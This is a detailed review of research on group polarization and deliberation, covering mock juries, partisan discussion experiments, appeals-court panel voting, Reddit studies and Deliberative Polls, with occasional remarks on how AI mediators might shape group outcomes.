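Exxon helped pay for the research. In 1994 a jury had ordered the company to pay $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so it had a direct interest in evidence that juries set such awards badly. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2008, the majority mentioned this line of mock-jury research but declined to rely on it because of the funding, though the justices cut the award to about $500 million for other reasons. Exxon's funding does not make the results wrong. The pattern in the ratings agrees with what other psychologists had found for decades, and it is hard to see how it helped Exxon. The pattern in the dollar awards did help the company, so it has a greater need for confirmation by researchers with a different sponsor.

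### The opposite shift in criminal cases

Mock juries in criminal cases tend to move toward leniency. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reviewed the evidence in *Asymmetric Influence in Mock Jury Deliberation* (1988). They found that jurors who favor acquittal usually have more influence than an equal number who favor conviction, so a jury that starts out evenly divided is more likely to acquit.

They then varied the standard of proof. The advantage for acquittal appeared when jurors were told to convict only if the evidence left no reasonable doubt, the rule in criminal trials, but not when they were told to decide which side was more probably right. Under the first rule, someone who wants an acquittal needs only one doubt that the others can't dismiss, whereas someone who wants a conviction has to answer every doubt.

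An evenly divided jury has no initial lean to amplify, so its movement toward acquittal is not group polarization. As with the rise in dollar awards, a feature of the task favors one side whatever the members think at the start. If MacCoun and Kerr had studied only juries that already leaned toward acquittal, they could not have distinguished this effect from polarization. The instructions for an AI mediator could favor one side in the same way. If a developer tells the system to recommend the more cautious option whenever serious doubts remain, members who prefer caution will need fewer arguments to prevail than the others, and groups that already lean toward caution will appear to polarize.

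### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) describes an experiment that, unlike the jury study, sorted people by their opinions. Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran it in Colorado in the summer of 2005. They recruited people in Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, and screened them to make sure that they fitted their city's reputation. The 63 participants formed ten like-minded groups, five in each city. The groups discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples, and whether the United States should join a treaty on global warming. Each discussion lasted 15 minutes, and the researchers told the groups to seek consensus. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement).

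| Average opinion | Boulder, before | Boulder, after | Colorado Springs, before | Colorado Springs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming treaty | 9.19 | 9.44 | 5.13 | 2.97 |
| Affirmative action | 5.81 | 6.38 | 2.84 | 1.61 |
| Civil unions | 9.22 | 9.69 | 2.48 | 2.19 |
| All three | 8.07 | 8.50 | 3.48 | 2.26 |

Averaged over the three issues, the gap between the cities grew from 4.59 to 6.24 points. In 26 of the 30 discussions, the group moved further in the direction it already leaned. If each discussion had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of 26 or more such shifts would be about 1 in 34,000. That figure overstates the certainty, because the same ten groups held all 30 discussions and a group that polarized on one issue may have been more likely to polarize on the next. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the direction of the shifts. Members' views also moved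 closer together, with the median standard deviation within a group falling from 1.17 to 0.69. By the definitions used here, the groups therefore both polarized and converged.

Colorado Springs accounts for about three-quarters of the widening, and its change on the global warming treaty alone accounts for more than two-fifths. On the treaty, the people in Boulder started at 9.19 and could rise by at most 0.81, while those in Colorado Springs could fall by more than four points. The larger change in Colorado Springs therefore doesn't show that conservatives are easier to move.

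The conservatives' average on the treaty was 5.13, close to the midpoint of 5.5, so despite their shared politics they either disagreed with one another about it or had no strong view. Some of the fall in their average may therefore be majority shift, with undecided people and dissenters joining the rest, but the averages do not show how much.

The experiment had no control group that answered the questions twice without a discussion in between. This matters less for the widening gap between the cities, because each city is a partial check on the other. A news report or a change of mood that affected everyone alike would have moved both cities in the same direction, but they moved apart. It is less certain that discussion caused the narrowing within groups, because some narrowing might have occurred without it, as happened in the control groups that Goyal and colleagues analyzed.

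The instruction to seek consensus also complicates the results, because it gave members a reason to look for a position that everyone could accept, and perhaps to keep their doubts to themselves. Every group had the same instruction, so the experiment can't show whether like-minded people would have moved as far if they had been free to disagree. This limits its usefulness for studying AI mediators, whose purpose is to produce agreement. The researchers also didn't form any groups with members from both cities, so the results don't show what the same people would have done in mixed groups.

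### British partisans in like-minded and mixed groups

In *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) compared single-party and mixed discussion groups in England. They recruited Labour and Conservative supporters through Facebook advertisements, and 724 people joined online sessions between September and December 2021. The subject was the New Plan for Immigration, the Conservative government's proposal for stricter asylum rules. After a five-minute video, most participants talked for half an hour in one of 86 groups of six to eight people. About half of the groups contained supporters of only one party, and the other half had equal numbers from both. The researchers assigned people by alphabetical order of first name, which is unrelated to their opinions, and did not tell them how the groups were formed.

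Unlike most of the older experiments, this one was preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. A small number of participants watched the video and answered the questions without any discussion. The estimates below compare the change in opinion among those participants, and in the like-minded groups, with the change in mixed groups. They use a scale that combines three questions and runs from 0 (against the plan) to 10 (in favor).

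| Change compared with mixed groups | Conservatives | Labour supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded discussion | +0.54 | −0.65 |
| No discussion | −0.15 | +0.24 |

Each party's supporters moved further toward their own side in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. Combining the two estimates, the gap between the parties was about 1.2 points wider after discussion in like-minded groups. Supporters had started far apart, with Conservative participants averaging 7.8 and Labour participants 2.2, so the scale left little room for them to move further apart.

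Hobolt and colleagues emphasize the comparison between like-minded and mixed groups, but comparing each with the people who had no discussion helps show where the difference came from. Relative to no discussion, like-minded discussion shifted Conservatives by +0.69 and Labour supporters by −0.89 (the first row minus the second). Mixed discussion did not bring the parties closer on this scale. Supporters of both parties in mixed groups ended up slightly nearer their own side than those who had no discussion, although the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. On one of the three questions, about removing asylum seekers who arrive illegally, Labour supporters in mixed groups became clearly more opposed than those who had no discussion. The experiment therefore suggests that like-minded discussion moved the parties further apart, and gives little reason to think that mixed discussion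 brought them closer. The second point is tentative because few people went without a discussion.

That seems to conflict with *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, where evenly divided groups of students closed much of the gap between their two halves. The topic may explain the difference, since the gap in those experiments shrank less on popular topics, and few topics in British politics are more familiar than immigration. If this is the reason, adding people from the other side will moderate a group mainly when they bring arguments the others have not heard.

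Hobolt and colleagues also measured affective polarization by asking how warmly people felt toward each party, on a scale of about 100 points, and subtracting the rival party's score from that of their own party. After discussion, this difference had grown by about 2 points in like-minded groups and shrunk by about 3 in mixed ones. The mixed groups therefore account for more than half of the effect on affective polarization, though they showed no sign of moderating opinions about the policy. The effect was also less general, since it was clear among Labour supporters but not statistically significant among Conservatives. Hobolt and colleagues speculate that supporters of a party in opposition may have more need to defend their side.

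The participants were more educated than the population and two to three times as likely to discuss politics regularly with friends, though neither trait changed the effect. The experiment covered a single issue in a country with two dominant parties. Because the researchers sorted people by party, a like-minded group could still contain a Conservative who disliked the plan or a Labour voter who approved of it. As in Colorado, an average shift may partly reflect such people moving toward their group's majority view.

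### Briefing material and moderators

Random assignment, as in the English experiment, isolates the effect of group composition. To do this cleanly, researchers keep everything else simple and often leave out features that organizers of a public consultation would include. The Colorado groups had no balanced briefing material and no trained moderator. The English groups had a short video and a trained facilitator, but the facilitators had instructions to let the conversation develop naturally and to step in only to prompt more of it. Hobolt and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted something close to an ordinary political conversation.

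On the persuasive-arguments account, both omissions should increase the drift. A briefing that sets out the case for each side would give a like-minded group arguments its members are unlikely to raise. A moderator can ask for objections and make time for the one person who has some. Hobolt and colleagues cite two studies, by Esterling, Fung and Lee (2021) and by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), in which discussion under rules of respect and openness made opinions less extreme even in like-minded groups. They think the structure of those discussions is the likely reason. Their own result is therefore a poor guide to what a well-prepared citizens' panel would do, and a better guide to an online meeting set up without much thought.

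Some facilitation may even add to the drift. The English facilitators began by asking each participant in turn for a brief opinion of the plan, so everybody knew where the group stood before the main exchange of arguments. By the end, 77 percent of Conservatives and 94 percent of Labour supporters in like-minded groups said that most of their group voted as they did, although nobody had told them. The opening round also made each member state a position aloud, and Brauer and colleagues found that stating a view repeatedly makes it more extreme. An AI facilitator that opened with the same round would start both processes before contributing any arguments. Hobolt and colleagues used the round in all their groups, so their experiment cannot show how much of the shift it caused. A researcher could find out by having half of the groups begin with the arguments instead.

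## Records of court panels and online communities

In 1999, Sunstein argued that group polarization should also occur outside the laboratory, on courts where several judges sit together and in internet discussion groups. He expected, for example, that members of a hypothetical online group worried about Chinese spying would end up fearing something like a cover-up. Researchers have used court and online forum records, which cover many years, to study how people behave in like-minded groups when the stakes are real. These records seldom show what people thought before a discussion, so they are better evidence of who people associate with than of how discussion changes them.

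### How appeals judges vote in different company

The US federal courts of appeals decided about 50,000 cases in 2020, most of them in three-judge panels, where two votes decide the case. Researchers usually classify the judges by the party of the president who appointed them. Party is a crude guide to a judge's views, but it lets researchers compare how the same judge votes when she sits with two colleagues from her own party and when she sits with none.

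Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, collected 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 individual votes, mostly from areas of law where they expected political disagreement. They used a simple rule to code each vote as liberal or conservative. In disability discrimination cases, for example, they counted a vote to give the plaintiff any relief as liberal. The table shows the percentage of liberal votes, and its last two rows give the average for the ten areas where the two parties' appointees tended to vote differently.

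| Area of law | Judge's party | Two colleagues from own party | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | Republican | 37 | 49 | 65 |
| | Democratic | 82 | 80 | 61 |
| Disability discrimination | Republican | 18 | 25 | 42 |
| | Democratic | 50 | 48 | 32 |
| Abortion | Republican | 50 | 48 | 53 |
| | Democratic | 73 | 71 | 68 |
| Capital punishment | Republican | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| | Democratic | 37 | 44 | 40 |
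| Average of ten areas | Republican | 30 | 35 | 44 |
| | Democratic | 63 | 51 | 45 |

Republican and Democratic appointees who sat with one colleague from each party differed by 16 points on average. The gap was 33 points when all three judges on a panel came from the same party, and it almost vanished between judges who were outnumbered by the other party. Sunstein later reported a similar pattern in a larger collection of votes, with a gap of 15 points overall and 34 points between the two kinds of unified panel. The most extreme area was gay rights, where Republican appointees on unified panels cast 14 percent of their votes in favor and their Democratic counterparts cast all of theirs in favor.

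The averages hide differences between types of case. In affirmative action and disability cases, Democratic appointees voted almost the same way with one Democratic colleague as with two, and changed mainly when they were the only Democratic appointee on the panel. That is what we would expect if outnumbered judges give way, and there is little sign that like-minded judges pushed one another further. In sex discrimination cases, however, Democratic appointees sided with the plaintiff 75 percent of the time on all-Democratic panels and no more than 50 percent of the time on mixed ones. Contrary to the expected pattern, when Black plaintiffs sued over race discrimination at work, Republican appointees supported them more often on all-Republican panels (43 percent) than when they sat with one colleague from each party (30 percent). Sunstein and colleagues had no good explanation for this result.

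In abortion and capital punishment cases, Republican and Democratic appointees voted differently, but the other judges on the panel had little effect on their votes. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that judges hold these convictions too firmly to be moved, and Sunstein's later data showed the same pattern in national security cases. However, the abortion sample contained only 101 cases, so about 300 votes were spread over six combinations of judge and colleagues, and a ten-point difference between two of those combinations could easily be chance. An effect as large as the one among Republican appointees in affirmative action cases would probably have shown up, but a modest one might not have.

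The 2004 study also found three areas in which Democratic and Republican appointees barely differed, leaving little difference for colleagues to amplify: criminal appeals, claims that the government had taken private property, and challenges to Congress's power over interstate commerce. The finding on criminal appeals, which came from only three courts, has not held up. Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, analyzed about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020 and found that a panel's political makeup was associated with the outcome in categories covering about 90 percent of cases. The working-paper version, Cohen (2024), lists criminal appeals among the categories in which the weaker party had better odds when a panel had more Democratic appointees. These differences could arise without judges influencing each other, because a panel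 with more Democratic appointees has more votes on that side.

### Why the assignment of judges matters

Random assignment makes the court records much stronger evidence than most observational data, where people usually pick their company. It makes the judges and cases on unified panels the same, on average, as those on mixed ones. If judges chose their own colleagues, the most committed conservatives might seek one another out, and all-Republican panels would vote more conservatively even if the judges had no influence on one another. The same could happen if court staff sent different kinds of cases to different panels.

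Judges are not assigned to panels perfectly at random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, compared more than 10,000 actual panels, formed between 2008 and 2013, with over a billion that a computer drew at random from the same judges. In four of the twelve regional courts, the number of Republican appointees per panel differed from what random assignment would produce. Their test would have flagged about one court by chance. The largest difference was in the Ninth Circuit, in the western states, which had 505 all-Democratic panels instead of the expected 442. They saw no sign of manipulation, and courts do have to work around vacations, avoid giving a judge several sittings in a row, and accommodate semi-retired judges who work part-time.

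If a panel has only Republican appointees because a Democratic appointee was on vacation, it still makes a fair comparison, as long as nobody chose its cases to suit it. Cohen and Dehejia (2024, revised March 2026) checked this in *Judges Judging Judges* and found that panels appeared to receive their cases at random.

The 2004 study used only published opinions, which may bias its results because judges decide whether to publish after they know who is on the panel. If unified and mixed panels publish different kinds of cases, their published cases are not comparable, even if the court drew the panels fairly. Cohen's data include unpublished decisions and also show an effect of panel makeup, so selective publication cannot explain all of the effect.

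### From colleagues to discussion

Random assignment shows that colleagues affect how judges vote, but not whether discussion does. Appeals judges never vote alone, so researchers have no private opinions from before the discussion to compare with the final votes and cannot apply the formula for group polarization. The difference between unified and mixed panels might come from like-minded judges becoming more extreme, from outnumbered judges holding back, or from both. The English experiment on immigration could separate these explanations because it included participants who had no discussion, a comparison group that the courts lack.

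Majority rule explains part of the gap between the decisions of all-Republican and all-Democratic panels. In the areas where Sunstein and colleagues found that panels differed, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 50 percent. If three judges voted independently at those rates, an all-Republican panel would reach a liberal decision 27 percent of the time and an all-Democratic panel 50 percent, a gap of 23 points. The actual figures were 29 and 64 percent, a gap of 35 points. Something else must explain the other 12 points, though that number is unreliable because the individual voting rates come from judges who were already sitting with colleagues, often from the other party. If mixed panels pull judges' votes together, the rates would differ by more than 16 points when judges voted alone, and majority rule would explain more of the gap.

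Judges' wish for unanimity could explain much of the rest. Most appeals end in a 3–0 decision, and a dissent takes time to write and rarely changes anything. Sunstein and colleagues describe an informal bargain in which judges don't dissent from one another's opinions unless the disagreement is serious. In *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns*, Fischman (2015) reanalyzed eleven earlier studies and added three new datasets. In almost every type of case, each colleague's vote made a judge about 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way. He argues that a strong norm of consensus fits this uniform pattern and can explain nearly all of the apparent influence of colleagues' party, gender and race.

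A rough calculation with the averages in the table supports him. If a Democratic appointee replaces a Republican one, the new colleague is about 16 points more likely to cast a liberal vote. Forty percent of 16 is about 6, so each of the other judges should become about 6 points more likely to cast one too. In the table, each such replacement adds between 5 and 12 points. A norm of consensus could therefore produce a large part of the effect without changing anyone's mind. If so, the records show something closer to a choice shift than to group polarization. People who receive a draft from an AI mediator may be in a similar position if they can sign it with one click but have to write a paragraph to object.

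Sunstein and colleagues think that a one-sided argument pool is the most convincing explanation for why unified panels polarize. They discuss the objection that every panel hears from lawyers for both sides, and reply that something common to all panels can't explain why they differ. That is true, but a difficulty remains. Judges on a unified panel have at least read the opposing case, whereas a like-minded group in Colorado had to think of it unaided. If unified panels still polarize, supplying counterarguments may not be enough to prevent polarization when nobody in the group wants to press them.

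They also suggest that a lone judge from the other party can act as a whistleblower by pointing out when her colleagues' preferred result conflicts with the law. Their evidence comes from an earlier study of cases in which judges had to accept a government agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. In cases where one might expect Republican appointees to oppose the agency, all-Republican panels upheld its reading 33 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for panels with one Democratic appointee. A dissenter in a discussion about values may have less effect, because she often can't appeal to a rule that the others also recognize, as a judge can.

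The outsider's identity also matters. Cohen finds that a lone Republican appointee moderates two Democratic colleagues more than a lone Democratic appointee moderates two Republicans. An organizer who adds one dissenter to every group may therefore move some groups more than others.

Some of the influence on judges comes from outside the panel. In sex discrimination cases, *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* found that judges on mixed panels voted differently depending on how the other judges in their circuit leaned. Panel effects also change over time. Cohen and Dehejia examined more than 400,000 cases to see whether panels treated trial judges from their own party more gently. In published cases after 2000, all-Republican panels reversed Republican-appointed trial judges about 39 percent of the time. All-Democratic panels reversed those judges about 9 percentage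 points more often, but they reversed Democratic-appointed trial judges only 6 points more often than all-Republican panels did. This favoritism was not significant before 2000, but it later appeared even among judges appointed before then. Because panels had three members in both periods, a theory of how three people confer can't explain the change without also accounting for the politics around them.

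### Joining a community and changing within it

People choose which online communities to join, unlike judges, whom court staff assign to panels. Suppose a forum has 100 users who average 6 on a ten-point scale, and 50 newcomers who average 8 join it. The forum's average rises to 6.7 although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who compared only the two averages might conclude that members had made one another more extreme, so researchers need to follow individual users over time.

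Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, did this on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums. They analyzed 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018, covering the full public commenting history of 34.7 million users. They placed about 10,000 forums on a scale from left to right according to which users the forums had in common, without reading the comments. For instance, a forum whose users also comment in the forum for Conservatives is further to the right than one whose users also comment in the forum for Democrats. Reddit is convenient for such a study because, over those years, it did little to personalize what people saw, and users mostly found forums for themselves.

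Reddit users who commented in strongly partisan forums preferred like-minded company. The most left-wing forums held 8 percent of all political discussion, but people who commented there did on average 44 percent of their political commenting in such forums. For the most right-wing forums, the figures were 16 and 62 percent. Reddit as a whole also became much more polarized around the 2016 US presidential election, but individual users rarely moved toward the extremes. Most of the change came from new users and from existing users who had not discussed politics before, and all of the sharp increase was on the right. Polarization was unrelated to how long people had been active on the site and instead followed events in national politics.

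This is good evidence against the idea that Reddit gradually drew its existing users toward the political extremes. It is much weaker evidence against group polarization, because the study gives every comment the score of the forum where it appears, whatever the comment says. The study can therefore detect users moving to more extreme forums, but it would show no change in someone who stayed in the same conservative forum for five years and became much more extreme.

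*Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians* (2023) fills part of this gap by classifying the text of comments. It measured hostility toward the other side in posts that mentioned any of 215 political figures and organizations. On Reddit, hostility on the right peaked between 2016 and 2020, and the main cause was again the arrival of new right-leaning users, who joined a forum devoted to Donald Trump. The two studies agree about the newcomers despite using different measures, but they cover the same site and much of the same period. Hostility is also closer to affective polarization than to a position on an issue. Neither study can show what the newcomers' views would have been if they had joined a politically mixed forum, or no forum at all.

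### Changing the feed, and mixed teams of editors

An experiment can come closer to answering that question by changing whose views people see. During the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta on an experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users. For three months, they cut what some users saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. The change had no measurable effect on how extreme the users' political views were or how much they disliked the other party, among other attitudes. If like-minded content were steadily making people's views more extreme, reducing it should have slowed or reversed that shift.

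The result rules out a large, quick effect of that kind, but not one that had built up over years, since three months with less of the same content may not undo it. Most of the participants' exposure also consisted of scrolling through posts, which, unlike a discussion, doesn't require a person to state a view, defend it or reach agreement with anyone. In laboratory groups, repeatedly stating a view was itself a cause of more extreme opinions.

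Wikipedia's editors have to agree on the text of an article. Feng Shi and colleagues reported in 2019 that teams with committed editors from both the left and the right produced better articles than one-sided teams or teams of moderates. They inferred editors' politics from the articles each had worked on before. Mixed teams argued more, and their debates stayed closer to the content. This suggests that people with opposing politics don't always entrench each other online. But the study measured article quality, not the editors' opinions, and editors choose what to work on, so those who join a mixed team may be unusually willing to cooperate. Wikipedia also requires sources and a neutral point of view, which gives opponents a shared standard to argue from, much as the law does for judges.

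Court and Reddit records can show whether differences persist or grow over years, which a 15-minute discussion in Colorado cannot. The court data cover 35 years of binding decisions, and the Reddit data cover 14 years of ordinary conversation. In both, the largest changes coincided with shifts in national politics. But over such long periods people also follow the news, change jobs, and join or leave the group, so discussion is only one possible cause of the changes.

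## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Organizers of public deliberation can ask participants privately what they think before they start talking, information that court and forum records seldom provide. They also decide who meets whom and under what rules. In a citizens' assembly, members, usually chosen by lot, learn about a topic, hear from experts and agree on recommendations. In a Deliberative Poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample discusses policy without having to reach agreement, and the result is a survey of what its members think afterward. The polls are more useful for studying group polarization because an assembly's recommendations show where the group ended up but not whether any member's private views changed.

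### How a Deliberative Poll works

A typical poll takes a weekend and goes as follows:

1. The organizers draw a random sample of the population. They pay people to come and cover their travel, so that those with little interest in politics turn up too.
2. Everyone answers a private questionnaire about the policies.
3. The organizers send out balanced briefing material on the issues.
4. They assign people at random to small groups, which have about 15 members on average.
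5. Trained moderators lead the discussions with a light hand and do not push for consensus.
6. Between discussions, the groups put questions to panels of experts with opposing views.
7. Everyone privately answers the same questionnaire again.

Several of these steps should counteract the causes of drift. Random assignment makes each group a small sample of the population, which widens the argument pool. Participants don't have to reach agreement, so they don't need to drop objections for the group's sake. Moderators also discourage votes, shows of hands and even statements of overall preference, which gives participants less to compare themselves with. Someone may say that a policy would raise rents, for example, but is discouraged from saying that she opposes it. The facilitators in the English immigration experiment did nearly the opposite by starting with a round of opinions.

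### Small groups in 21 polls

Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues measured how opinions moved in 372 small groups with 5,736 participants, who discussed 139 policy issues, mostly in the United States and Britain. They looked at group polarization, convergence (which they call homogenization) and *domination*, the movement of a group's mean toward the starting position of its more advantaged members. Movement away from that position counts as the opposite of domination. They counted men, and people with above-median education or income, as advantaged.

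| | Average, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Share of cases in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | +0.013 | 59.5% |
| Group polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to +0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

The ranges for domination cover sex, education, income and all three combined. Groups moved toward the midpoint slightly more often than toward the nearer extreme, and the average shift of −0.022 on the 0-to-1 scale is only 0.13 of a point on a seven-point scale. By comparison, the like-minded groups in Colorado moved away from the midpoint by about 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. Individual answers in the polls did change, by 0.20 on average, which is more than a point on a seven-point scale. Most of the results lie close to zero, so the small averages are not due to large shifts in opposite directions cancelling out.

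However, few of these groups were like-minded. If 60 percent of a population favors a policy, a random group of 15 will contain at least three opponents 97 percent of the time. The analysis is therefore good evidence that random groups do not routinely drift under these rules, but it can't show how a one-sided group would behave under them.

Random error in the answers may also explain some of the slight moderation. If a group seems to lean strongly in part because a few members misread a question, it will probably seem to lean less when surveyed again, whether or not its members have deliberated. Fishkin has an interest in the success of his own method, though others can check the public data.

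### America in One Room

The best-known poll, America in One Room, brought 523 registered voters from 47 states together for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, by Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, reports that the research organization NORC recruited the participants and that a control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending.

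Before the weekend, Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26 of the 49 proposals they were to discuss. Afterward they were closer on 22 of the 26, and the change was statistically significant on 19 (Stanford News, 2021). In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) also found a large fall in affective polarization.

These counts measure the gap between the two parties, not whether each small group moved further in the direction it leaned. They also treat a gap that shrank slightly the same as one that nearly closed. The control group matters because the researchers chose the 26 proposals for their wide gaps, and unusually wide gaps tend to shrink somewhat when people answer again. With that control, the experiment is good evidence that partisans can move closer together after a well-organized weekend of discussion in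 mixed groups.

### Sunstein and Fishkin on the polls

Sunstein and Fishkin agree that the polls show little drift but explain it differently. Sunstein regards drift as the normal result of like-minded discussion. He accepts that moderators, random selection and the absence of a vote can reduce it, as Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues point out in *Samtal om svenskan* (2018), a Finnish study of discussions about the Swedish language. Fishkin and his coauthors think that the experiments that found drift mostly studied ordinary talk, in which people have little information and make little effort to weigh the merits. They see drift as a symptom of poor deliberation and propose judging deliberative designs by how much polarization the designs produce.

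That proposal risks making the view impossible to refute, because if drift shows that people weren't really deliberating, no experiment could ever find that deliberation causes drift. A fairer test would use a group with most of the features of a Deliberative Poll but with members who all lean the same way. The group should still drift if the one-sided argument pool is the main cause, but not if carefully weighing the merits is enough to prevent it.

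### Like-minded groups with moderators

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, came close to running this test. They surveyed people in the Turku region of Finland about immigration, combining answers to 14 questions into a scale from 0 (against) to 14 (in favor). They left out people near the middle and invited volunteers from both sides to a one-day event in spring 2012.

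The 207 people who came formed 26 groups of about eight. Ten groups had only members with permissive views on immigration, five had only members with restrictive views, and eleven had four members from each side. Everyone saw a short factual briefing. A trained moderator then read out rules about respecting one another, giving reasons and staying open to other views, and the groups talked for more than three hours. A control group of 369 volunteers only filled in the surveys.

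| | Before | After | Change | Change minus that of control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive, mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
| Restrictive, control group | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 | |
| Permissive, like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Permissive, mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |
| Permissive, control group | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 | |

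The like-minded groups that began with restrictive views became more permissive, the opposite of group polarization, and those that began with permissive views polarized only slightly. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that deliberative norms curb group polarization.

The control group makes the experiment weaker evidence that procedure prevents drift than the raw changes suggest. Its members discussed nothing at the event, yet its permissive and restrictive members both moved half a point toward the middle. They may have read up on the subject after the first survey, or their first answers may have made them look more extreme than they were. Compared with the control group, the restrictive like-minded groups barely moved, and the permissive ones moved 0.80 points away from the middle. The gap between the two sides shrank by 1.0 point in the control group but by only 0.4 among people in like-minded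 groups. Moderated discussion among like-minded people therefore seems to have kept the sides further apart than no discussion would have. This comparison is rough, because there were only five restrictive groups and their members started closer to the middle than the control group did.

Relative to the control group, people in all four conditions became more permissive. Group polarization would have made the restrictive groups more restrictive. Something about the topic or the event therefore probably favored the permissive side, much as arguments for larger awards had an advantage in mock juries. Participants may have felt pressure to sound tolerant, but they answered the surveys anonymously, and those from restrictive like-minded groups moved another 0.42 points in the permissive direction over the next three weeks.

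Grönlund and colleagues suggest another explanation, that arguments resting on prejudice lose force when people have to justify themselves respectfully. People may disagree about whether this is a bias in the procedure, as someone who favors less immigration might say, or the purpose of deliberating. The same dispute would arise if an AI facilitator enforced similar rules.

### Which ingredient does the work

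All the groups in that experiment had a moderator and rules, so it shows the effect of membership under a single procedure. Lindell and colleagues instead varied the procedure and kept the type of membership the same. In November 2014 they brought together Finnish speakers to discuss the status of Swedish, Finland's second national language, which all pupils have to study. They analyzed 187 people in like-minded groups, with some groups in favor of Swedish and others against it. Everyone received neutral factual information and talked for two hours, either in person or by video.

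About half of the participants, chosen at random, were in groups with an active moderator and five rules. The rules were to take part equally, accept that nobody had the final truth, give reasons, treat one another with respect, and try to see the question from others' positions. The other groups had no rules, and their moderator watched without intervening.

On a scale from 0 (against Swedish) to 14 (in favor), both sides polarized without rules: opponents moved from 4.15 to 3.90 and supporters from 10.18 to 10.55. With rules and a moderator, opponents moved from 4.15 to 4.47 and supporters hardly moved. Across both sides, people moved an average of 0.31 points toward the extremes without this procedure and 0.16 points toward the middle with it.

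The difference also appeared on particular questions. Opponents in groups without rules became more doubtful that having two languages benefits the Finnish economy, while opponents in groups with rules became less doubtful. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern, but from the same experiment, so it isn't a replication.

This experiment is the best evidence that procedure itself reduces drift. It assigned the rules at random, so a general return toward the middle should have affected both conditions alike and can't explain the difference between them. But the effect was small, at 0.47 points on a 14-point scale. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty because they treated members of the same group as independent, even though those members had spent two hours influencing one another. Only the groups with the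 rules had an active moderator, so the experiment can't show whether a printed list of rules alone would have had as large an effect.

It does show that neutral information was not enough to prevent polarization, because the groups that polarized had received it too. In the immigration experiment, the share of correct answers to factual questions rose from 43 to 63 percent, with similar gains in like-minded and mixed groups. People who learned more did not generally change their opinions more. The one exception was permissive people in like-minded groups, who became more extreme only if they learned little.

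However, both briefings consisted mainly of facts. The organizers of the immigration event deliberately left out contested subjects such as crime and unemployment. Neither briefing presented the opposing arguments, which a like-minded group is unlikely to raise itself.

Mixed membership had a larger effect than rules and a moderator, although the two results come from different experiments on different topics. In the immigration experiment, the gap between the sides shrank by almost 1.9 points in mixed groups, 0.4 in like-minded groups and 1.0 in the control group. Nearly all of the movement came from the restrictive side. Restrictive participants moved further in the permissive direction if their group happened to include an immigrant, though only 28 people were in such groups. By contrast, mixed groups in the English experiment did not clearly bring the parties closer on immigration policy,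 perhaps because their discussions were shorter and less structured. The two countries' politics also differ, and neither experiment can show which difference explains the results.

Luskin and colleagues think that requiring a joint decision gives people a reason to go along with an emerging majority, which could increase drift. One of their explanations for the polls' results is that participants don't have to reach consensus. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a 2026 experiment in which 216 participants decided how to split real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. The experimenters varied whether groups were like-minded or mixed, and whether they had to be unanimous or used the median of their members' choices. Deliberation consistently moved allocations toward benchmarks of fairness, whatever the group's makeup.

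A duty to decide therefore doesn't always make groups more extreme. But keeping money from refugees may be hard to defend aloud, and if so, discussion would have favored generosity even in groups that started out selfish. The result also concerns allocations, so it is weaker evidence of whether anyone's private views on refugees changed. It would therefore be risky to infer that an AI mediator can safely ask like-minded people for a joint statement on any question.

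Some of a weekend event's effect may come from personal contact rather than from rules or briefings. Larry Diamond, one of the organizers of America in One Room, told Stanford News that participants got to know one another and developed empathy, and that attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others personally. If he is right, an exchange of short written opinions through an AI mediator would leave out something important. The event's results can't show how much personal contact mattered, because every participant also had the rules and briefings.

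### Who comes, and what lasts

Even with careful recruitment, many people drop out before the discussion. For the immigration experiment, the researchers wrote to 12,000 adults, of whom 4,681 answered, 805 volunteered and 207 took part. They had invited 183 people from each side, but 121 permissive people came and only 86 restrictive ones. The restrictive participants averaged 4.68 on the scale, compared with 4.28 for everyone initially invited from their side, so the strongest opponents of immigration were the most likely to stay away. In the language experiment, too, the opponents who took part were milder than those in the first survey. If extreme members have extra influence in a discussion, as Sunstein reports, like-minded groups that include them might shift more than these did.

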